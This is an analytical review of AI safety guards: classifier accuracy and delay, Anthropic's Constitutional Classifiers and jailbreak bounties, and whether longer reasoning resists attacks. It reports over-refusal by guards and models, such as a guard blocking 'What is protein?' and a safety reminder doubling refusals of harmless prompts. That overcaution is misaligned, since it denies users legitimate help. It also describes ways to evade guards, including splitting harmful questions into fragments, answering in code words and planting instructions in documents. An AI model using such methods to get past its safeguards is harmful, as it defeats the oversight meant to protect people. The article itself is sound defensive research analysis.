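*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 guard set-ups by F1 score and average delay. Twelve of them used general chat models as guards, with three kinds of instruction: short, detailed, and detailed with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each model's delay and its F1 score on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts.

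| Model acting as guard | Short instruction | Detailed instruction | Detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 s, 81.9 | 1.5 s, 90.9 | 4.8 s, 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4 s, 77.8 | 0.6 s, 86.2 | 1.9 s, 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 s, 90.6 | 4.5 s, 92.7 | 8.6 s, 89.5 |
| Mistral Large | 1.3 s, 78.2 | 1.6 s, 92.9 | 8.7 s, 84.2 |

Detailed instructions helped all four models. Adding reasoning then made the delay two to five times as long and lowered every model's score except Gemini's. Reasoning did better on very long prompts, where it raised Claude's score from 57 to 77.

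Because F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, a guard's score can rise or fall when it flags more or fewer prompts, even if it gets no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Microsoft's Azure filter, which answered in 0.07 seconds, scored a perfect 100 on one set of harmless but alarming prompts and 1 on one set of attacks, because it flagged almost nothing in either set. One of the best fast guards in the study, at 0.05 seconds, belongs to Enkrypt AI, whose employees wrote the study.

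Much smaller guards are possible. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a guard that uses a model of 33 million parameters to turn a prompt into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. A conventional classifier then scores the list. The team tried seven classifiers at one fixed threshold.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct | Mean delay | p99 delay |
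|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms | 326 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms | 285 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms | 464 ms |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 94.0% | 86 ms | 541 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms | 492 ms |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 92.8% | 117 ms | 355 ms |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 93.0% | 194 ms | 423 ms |

The slower classifiers caught no more than the fast ones. Nearest neighbours caught the least, but it also flagged the most conservatively and would have caught more at a lower threshold. The timings are rough, because each p99 comes from 100 prompts, a tenth of the minimum Gaikwad advises, and a second set of averages in the same paper reverses the order of LightGBM and HistGradientBoosting. The paper also reports that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03 with HistGradientBoosting, which is hard to reconcile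 with 5% of its flags being wrong at a threshold of 0.25.

The comparison with larger guards is even weaker. Ahmed and colleagues took their 255-millisecond figure for Meta's Llama Guard 2 from earlier work on other hardware. At its normal threshold, their own guard missed all 60 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a research or teaching scenario, which a larger language model might have caught.

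A newer type of fast guard, the decision model, reads the text and a question about it in one pass and returns a probability for each possible answer, without generating any text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists five, including TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, and warns that many people leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), Red Hat compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety, cost and delay, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently.

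The email-security company Abnormal compared models at a common standard, though for email attacks rather than chat. Its *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* counts how many attacks each model caught when 99% of its flags were correct. The Decisions API caught most of what the frontier language model luna-6-max caught, with a fraction of the delay. Every open model that Abnormal ran itself caught only a small fraction of the attacks.

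### What larger guards catch

The clearest evidence on size comes from guards that one developer trained the same way at several sizes. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tests 15 guards on the same Russian-language prompts, some plain and some disguised by methods such as swapping keyboard layouts and inserting symbols. It reports false alarms and misses separately, so readers can compare the misses of guards with similar false alarm rates.

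| Guard | Median delay | Plain prompts: false alarms, harm missed | Disguised prompts: false alarms, harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 37 ms | 7%, 14% | 12%, 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 97 ms | 4%, 9% | 4%, 18% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 153 ms | 3%, 8% | 5%, 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 17 ms | 3%, 12% | 5%, 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 72 ms | 3%, 10% | 3%, 21% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 14 ms | 2%, 5% | 13%, 13% |

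Within a family, the larger and slower guard was usually better on both kinds of error. Comparing the two YuFeng guards is the closest thing to a controlled test. With both at 3% false alarms, the larger one missed 10% of plain harmful prompts and the smaller one missed 12%, a small improvement for 55 milliseconds of extra delay. On disguised prompts, the larger guard missed 21% and the smaller one missed 31%, and the larger one also raised fewer false alarms.

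Size and delay predict a guard's accuracy much less well across model families than within one. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, took 86 milliseconds and missed 38% of the plain harmful prompts. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was the fastest guard and the best on plain prompts, but its developers wrote those prompts and used them during development. On disguised prompts its false alarm rate rose to 13%, so its lower miss rate on them is weak evidence that it detects them better.

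*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark, found a similar split between plain and disguised requests. It tested 33 systems, including specialised guards and general models such as GPT-5.4 prompted to act as guards. On ordinary harmful content, the best systems of each type caught 93% to 96%, with similarly low false-alarm rates, and the typical specialised guard was about five times faster. On jailbreaks, the general models had a higher median detection rate on three of four test sets. Their median false-alarm rate was also lower, so they didn't catch more just by flagging more. They were slower, and the closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. On jailbreaks, then, a provider does have to choose between speed and protection, at least with the guards on the market in mid-2026.

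### What reasoning catches

Written reasoning seems a worse way to improve a guard than making it larger, when false alarm rates are equal. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested a guard trained from Llama 3 8B on nine test sets, with and without reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at its normal threshold the reasoning guard also flagged 15.3% of the safe texts. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the guard caught 40.0% of the harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

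The difference comes from how the two versions score doubtful cases. A guard that answers immediately often gives them a middling probability, so a stricter threshold filters out those flags. Reasoning pushes nearly every score towards 0 or 1. In one example, the guard's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Wrong verdicts end up with scores as extreme as correct ones, so no threshold can separate them. The gap between the two versions narrows at false alarm rates of 3% and 5%.

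This result may not carry over to the Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained directly on expert judgments. Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in larger reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, but those weren't trained that way either. OpenAI's published scores are accuracies and F1, which can't show whether it does. Two-stage screening reduces the problem in any case. If the reasoner sees only 5% of requests and wrongly flags 15% of those, it wrongly blocks 0.75% of all traffic, though the true figure would be higher because escalated requests are the confusing ones.

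Reasoning also doesn't have to be slow. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in its internal activity instead of in written text. At 8 billion parameters, it took 57 milliseconds per request, against 792 for GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out. Its F1 score on requests was 82.8, against 81.0 for GuardReasoner. The two guards weren't compared at the same false-alarm rate, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the gain in speed is large.

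### The same guard at different speeds

How a provider runs a guard can affect its speed more than which guard it picks. *RealGuard* reports 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, while Oblakov and colleagues measured 63. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* tells customers to expect about 500 milliseconds per request from the same model in its live service. Oblakov and colleagues also timed their own guard at 14 milliseconds in one software configuration and 33 in another, with identical weights. The difference between 29 and 500 milliseconds is several times larger than the difference between the small and large guards in either family Oblakov and colleagues tested. A provider whose guard is slow should therefore look at how it runs the guard before switching to a smaller one that misses more.

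## Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper and harder to break

Anthropic has run guards called Constitutional Classifiers on its strongest models since it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and two papers describe how they work and how much computing they use. At first, the guards only blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By Anthropic's figures, the 2026 version uses about a twenty-ninth as much computing as the previous version and lets fewer attacks through. The evidence for the reduction in computing is much stronger than the evidence for the extra protection.

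### What the first version cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops the stream when the score crosses a threshold. Both are versions of Claude that Anthropic trained on examples that language models wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden topics (the "constitution").

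Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One attacker seemed to have succeeded, but had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard flagged the answer. The prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

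For the next version, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected, and wrote a much longer list of harmless topics. The success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

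Sharma and colleagues estimated that 23.7% from token prices, not from measured response times. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average answer had 607 tokens and the average prompt had 19,323, because each prompt includes the conversation so far and any attached documents. At the prices of the time ($3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million answer tokens for Sonnet, 80 cents per million prompt tokens for Haiku), the main model's work cost 6.71 cents and the guards' reading cost 1.59 cents, or 23.7% as much. About 97% of the guards' cost came from reading the prompt, which a guard can do alongside the main model, so the extra computing need not have delayed answers on a service with spare chips.

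Better protection did take more computing, though. Sharma and colleagues trained guards of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the output guard let harmful information through in 117 answers (1.17%) before cutting them off.

### Reading the answer next to the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to get around the paired guards. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful question through a long, harmless text and have the model piece them together. Or the attacker could have the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a guard that had not seen the prompt.

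Such tricks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, a single classifier that processes the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. It stores its computations on the prompt, so it doesn't have to start again with each new batch of tokens. Because it has the prompt as context, it can judge an answer about food flavorings differently when the prompt says to use that phrase as a code word.

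The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the paired guards, because a Haiku-sized model now also read the answers, which a smaller model had read before. But paid attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at less than half the rate. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as high-risk if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions.

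### Screening first, then almost free screening

The next system had two stages, like OpenAI's. A small guard, about a third of the size of the large one, read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the large guard, which was trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. If reading everything with the large guard takes 1 unit of compute, this arrangement takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small guard accounts for 77% of that, so to save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute. The measured saving was larger, a factor of 5.4, but newer models and better serving software account for a factor of 3, and screening for roughly another factor of two.

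It found one in a linear probe, the simplest version of the kind of classifier that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which the model uses to work out the next token. The probe takes those numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight it learned in training, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

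p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads from the main model. If the main model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so little computation because the main model has already interpreted the text.

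The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but most harmful exchanges begin with harmless words, and a probe that learns to flag every such opening will raise false alarms. Anthropic's team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger it, and weighted the training towards the tokens to which the probe gave the highest harm scores. Anthropic's probe can rate an opening as harmless until the harm appears, whereas StreamGuard's developers trained their guard to forecast harm from the opening.

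The team replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, with every guard set to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary chats in WildChat, a public collection. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, better than the small first-stage guard and almost as good as the Haiku 4.5 guard. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku guard's worked better than either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

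In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 guard. The verdict on escalated exchanges is a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% guard. The table compares all four systems, with cost relative to the paired guards.

| System | Model it protected | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
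|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

### Does "about 1%" add up?

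Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% extra computing. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives 0.83%, which fits.

The two papers agree less closely than they seem to. Anthropic's 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model on which any guard is a small share of the bill, while the 23.7% was for a Sonnet model. The papers must also measure cost differently. In the price-based estimate, reading answers made up only 3% of the guards' cost, so using a bigger model to read them could not have raised the total by 50%.

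Repeating the price calculation for the final system gives a rough check. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million prompt tokens, so having it read an average exchange costs 1.99 cents. If 5.5% of exchanges need this, the average cost is 0.11 cents, or 1.6% of the 6.71 cents that the exchange would cost on Sonnet 4.5. This assumes that escalated exchanges are no longer than others. An estimate of one or two percent seems safe, and it is still a small fraction of 23.7%.

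The "40x" saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The saving relative to the paired guards is 29x.

### Is the final system really harder to break?

The vulnerability rate fell by a factor of 3.7 from the first row of the table to the last, but the last figure rests on one vulnerability. The two systems together had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts, and the final system received 22% of those attempts. If both were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system. The chance that no more than one of the 14 did so is

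0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

Two equally robust systems would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, includes the paired guards' rate of 0.0187.

Pooling the three later systems, which all read the answer together with the prompt, strengthens the evidence a little. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same test against the paired guards gives a one-sided p of about 0.045. This is modest support for the exchange classifier but is not evidence about the probe in particular. The grouping was also chosen after seeing the numbers.

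Even these calculations are generous, because they treat attempts as independent. Attackers on the final system made 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, and many must have been small variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. The extra information should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But the lower pay for partial successes may have kept some attackers from submitting them, and an attack that works on only six of the eight questions still counts as high-risk.

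The protected models also differ, and Sonnet 4.5 may refuse more than Sonnet 3.7 did. Cunningham and colleagues give this little weight because the earlier paper found that the guards matter far more than the model's own training, and on that evidence they are probably right. In the 2025 prototype's tests, safety training alone lowered the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%, and adding both guards lowered it to 0.5%.

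The replay of 7,000 old attacks is better evidence for the probe, because it tests every guard on the same attacks at the same false alarm rate. The probe combined with the Haiku guard clearly performed best in that test. However, replayed attacks can't be adapted to a new defence. The team also chose the best mixing weight for each pair of guards on the same data it used to score them, though equal weights did nearly as well.

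Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the system with a small guard followed by a large one, which no bounty hunter did. The experts needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Refusals

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a chemistry-only guard and a few thousand conversations. The final system's rate is 32% lower than that of the paired guards in the same table, but higher than the rates of the two middle systems. Refusals rose by 39% from the third row to the fourth.

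Some of the final system's advantage in robustness may therefore come from a stricter setting. The rates also weren't measured in quite the same way. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without blocking anything, while the other three come from the first week of real deployment. All four rates are tiny. At 0.05%, one exchange in 2,000 is refused, and some of those refusals are correct.

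According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic began using the cheaper filtering system earlier in 2026. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5 with guards that also covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a guard flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Understanding AI's writer triggered the guards by asking, "What is protein?" Anthropic said the older model stepped in during under 5% of sessions and admitted that the guards were stricter than ideal.

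A session contains many exchanges, so 5% of sessions can't be set directly against 0.05% of exchanges. But the likely difference is large, and it came from Anthropic's choice of what to block. Since then the company has been loosening the guards:

| Date (2026) | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions; roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users |
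| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall; cybersecurity down about 60%, biology about 40% |

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the August figure, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the September one. The two may describe the same change, so they shouldn't be multiplied. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1's guards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the November figures and reports Anthropic's statement that the guards are as robust as before. If that is right, better guards removed more than half of the blocks without reducing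 protection. However, the percentage cuts don't show how many harmless requests Fable still blocks, because they come without a starting rate, and Anthropic gave no attack counts like those in the 2026 paper to support its statement.

### The delay that nobody has published

Neither paper reports how much delay the classifiers add. Sharma and colleagues list latency and time to first token among their design goals. Anthropic mentioned "only moderate compute overhead" when it deployed the classifiers with Opus 4, but it gave no timings when it launched Opus 4 or Fable 5.

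Part of the delay can be estimated. The probe adds negligible computation to the main model's work on each token, so the roughly 94.5% of traffic that it clears should feel no delay. For the rest, a Haiku-sized guard has to read the exchange. On Epoch AI's curve for GPT-6.1 Sol, each extra 1,000 prompt tokens adds about 16 milliseconds, and at that rate an average 19,300-token prompt takes 0.3 seconds. If the service holds the text back during that time, the two-stage formula gives a mean delay of only 17 milliseconds, but p95 latency would include the pause because slightly more than 5% of traffic is escalated. If the service keeps streaming at 100 tokens per second, nobody waits, but a user whose exchange is flagged sees about 30 more tokens before the guard finishes. A guard that had already read the earlier turns would be faster.

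Fable's fallback probably causes a longer wait than the guards themselves, because another Claude model has to read the flagged prompt and start its own answer. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If the flag comes midway through Fable's reply, the user has already waited for text that Fable won't finish. Reducing false alarms therefore also shortens the wait for users whose harmless requests would have been flagged.

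## Letting a model think longer before it answers

Anthropic's classifiers add little delay because they run while the main model is writing. Reasoning, by contrast, delays the answer until the model has finished thinking. It may help the model detect that a request breaks the rules, and it gives the provider a written record to inspect. Findings differ on how much protection the extra time provides.

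### What the wait costs

Many services offer a setting called reasoning effort, with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls roughly how much a model writes to itself before it answers. The reasoning adds to the wait for the first visible word:

time to first visible token = time to first token + (reasoning tokens ÷ generation speed)

The example service starts writing after 0.4 seconds and produces 100 tokens per second. With 200 reasoning tokens, the user sees the first word of the answer after 2.4 seconds. With 2,000, the wait is 20.4 seconds, about four times as long as a 500-token answer takes to write. At 750 tokens per second, the wait with 2,000 reasoning tokens falls to about 3.1 seconds. Faster hardware shortens the user's wait, but the provider still generates five times as many tokens as for the answer alone.

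### OpenAI's case for more thinking time

By January 2025, attackers had found jailbreaks for every leading model, and making models larger had barely helped. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without training them against any of the attacks.

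Many of the tests gave the model a maths problem along with a block of text that the attacker controlled and the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These goals are trivial, but they make it clear whether an attack worked. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered factual questions from a web page containing planted instructions.

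The team counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so a refusal would also have counted as a failed attack. The scores therefore can't fully separate better judgement from more caution, though a model has little reason to refuse a sum or a factual question. The scores are weaker evidence about requests for dangerous help, where the safe response is to refuse.

The study covered such requests too. Robustness against 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily as reasoning increased. The team also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. The testers sought erotic, illegal, extremist or self-harm content and collected 20 successful prompts per level. The team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

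| Requested reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of 80 prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest level, testers needed about twice as many attempts as at the lowest, which would put off a casual attacker but not a determined one. Levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard to attack directly, and on the transferred prompts the top three levels differed by about two prompts out of 80. The table lists levels rather than response times, so it can't show how much longer users wait for the extra protection.

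Zaremba and colleagues also reported cases in which more reasoning did not help, or did harm:

- Some rules are ambiguous. When an attacking language model was free to reword harmful requests, it succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning level. Its usual first move was to remove the harmful intent, and the answer to the reworded question often broke no rule. Extra time to apply a rule is no use if the rule doesn't settle the case.
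- At very low levels, more reasoning sometimes made attacks work better. The model needed some reasoning just to follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by seven.
- Attackers could talk a model into reasoning less. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A provider can watch for it, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.
- Some long reasoning was unproductive. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of requests with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. The team thinks the model was stuck in loops. Those users would wait longest and get less protection.

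A follow-up, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026), adds that the benefit shrinks when attackers can use images or the model's gradients, which show how to adjust an input to change the output. It argues that extra reasoning can still help in those cases.

### When the reasoning is visible or can act

OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it lengthened the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used a method called budget forcing on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When the model reached the budget, the software ended the reasoning and prompted for a final answer. If the model was about to stop early, the software added the word "Wait," and the model continued reasoning.

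Researchers tested models against three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document the model is processing. In prompt extraction, a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its own instructions. The third kind was plain harmful requests. When its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of injections to about 75%, and from about 60% of extraction attempts to 80%. The models' responses to harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every budget. For the first two attacks, the prompts told the models explicitly what to ignore or protect, so reasoning gave them time to apply a clear rule. At 100 tokens per second, writing 16,000 tokens takes 160 seconds, while writing 100 takes one second.

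Those scores count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted the reasoning as well, more of it made every kind of attack more successful. The share of injections that left no trace in the reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to under 20%. They explain this with a simple formula. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something harmful or secret, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

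1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token of reasoning has an independent one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Longer reasoning includes everything in its opening, so counting a failure anywhere in the reasoning nearly guarantees that longer reasoning looks worse. Only the size of the drop in safety is informative, and its importance depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, but someone who plants an instruction in a document usually cares only about what the model finally does.

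Hiding the reasoning from users, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, removes most of this problem. But some models can call other software while they reason, and a harmful call does damage even if nobody sees the reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-Reasoning avoided unsafe calls in all tests with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87% of tests with a budget of 8,000. These models had no real tools, so the result only suggests a risk. Having a guard approve each call before it runs, as with an agent's other actions, matters more if the model reasons for longer.

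### Requests that hide their purpose

Reasoning seems most useful against harmful requests when their purpose is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete fragments, scattered them through long documents, and asked models a neutral question about each document. When a request appeared in one piece, 15 leading models gave safe responses 95% to 100% of the time on average. When the models had to assemble it from fragments, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% in documents of 64,000 tokens. A response counted as unsafe only if it fully provided the harmful help, so some "safe" responses may have been partial answers.

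The open model GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but added much less safety than going from low to medium.

The 27.0% average is doubtful, because Fu and colleagues also report low-effort results of 72% without surrounding text and 12% at 64,000 tokens. Even if the model had failed every time at the one other length they tested, the average would be 28%. The separate results still clearly show that raising effort from medium to high helped mostly in the longest documents. Without surrounding text, safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. In the longest documents, they rose from 12% to 40% to 63%.

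For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the study also reports the length of the reasoning in characters for documents of 16,000 tokens. Assuming about four characters per token and 100 tokens per second, we can roughly estimate the wait from this length.

| Effort | Reasoning length | Added wait | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 0.8 s | 7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 4.9 s | 60% |
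| High | 3,884 characters | 9.7 s | 76% |

Moving from low to medium effort adds about 13 percentage points per extra second of waiting, and moving from medium to high adds about 3. At low effort, the model put the fragments together but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 73% of cases, compared with 13% at high effort.

At its default settings, GPT-OSS-20B could also assemble fragments that added up to something harmless, reconstructing the whole correctly 95% to 100% of the time, so it wasn't just refusing every fragmented request. That comparison did not vary the reasoning effort, so it can't show whether high effort makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

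### Is the verdict settled before the reasoning starts?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

Probes trained on each model's internal activity at the first reasoning token, before the model had written any real reasoning, predicted whether it would eventually refuse with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refused prompt than to a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The early signal is strong, but when a cut-off was used to turn the scores into predictions, the probes were right only about 76% to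 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and answers.

Next, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers at each point. They used the formula 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, to measure how much the answers disagreed. The score is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average score was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split gives. They conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a decision that the model has already made.

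If the model answers directly from the cut, this test can miss a change in its verdict. The model could reliably comply after 20% of its reasoning and reliably refuse after all of it, and disagreement would be low both times. Another comparison partly fills this gap, using 32 sampled answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority verdict was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, three of the models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

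The team then tested nine published methods for making reasoning models safer. Most lowered the attack success rate only by making the models refuse more harmless requests. The method that needs the least compute, SafePath, starts the reasoning with a five-word reminder to think about safety.

| Model | Attack success, without and with reminder | Over-refusal, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
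| Qwen3-8B | 87%, 68% | 6%, 14% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71%, 31% | 21%, 49% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47%, 32% | 39%, 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27%, 23% | 45%, 49% |

The reminder takes well under a tenth of a second to process, yet on Olmo it cut attack success by 40 points and raised over-refusal by 28. A large fall in attack success therefore need not come from careful thought. Training methods often lowered attack success and raised over-refusal too. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen's attack success from 87% to 31% and raised its over-refusal from 6% to 45%. The over-refusal figures would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because the team chose harmless prompts that look harmful.

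### Why the studies disagree

The studies mostly measured different things. Reasoning helped most where the model only had to apply a clear rule, as in the arithmetic and prompt injection tests. It helped little on plainly harmful requests that good models already refuse, or on ambiguous ones where reasonable people would disagree about the answer. Requests with a hidden purpose fall between these. The model has to discover the purpose, and extra time helped it do so in Fu and colleagues' results.

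The effect of longer thinking also depends on the model. The steep gains with higher effort came from the two GPT-OSS models. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B refused more when it reasoned, and it also refused more harmless prompts. Some of the gain on fragmented requests may therefore be extra caution, though the two studies used very different prompts. Providers can't assume that other models would gain as much, and some might even become less safe. The evidence of an early verdict comes from fairly small open models and may not hold for the much larger ones behind commercial services.

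Longer reasoning should also be compared with faster ways to get the same protection. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, is partly a defence against fragmented requests. If a classifier like that catches most of what high effort catches, the 10-second wait isn't on the frontier between safety and speed. None of these studies compared the two directly.

Zaremba and colleagues point out that a provider can reserve higher reasoning effort for high-stakes traffic. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and then sends email is a good candidate, because reasoning has helped most consistently against prompt injection and users of agents already expect to wait. There is little evidence that high effort makes answers to short chat questions safer.

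### Written reasoning as a record

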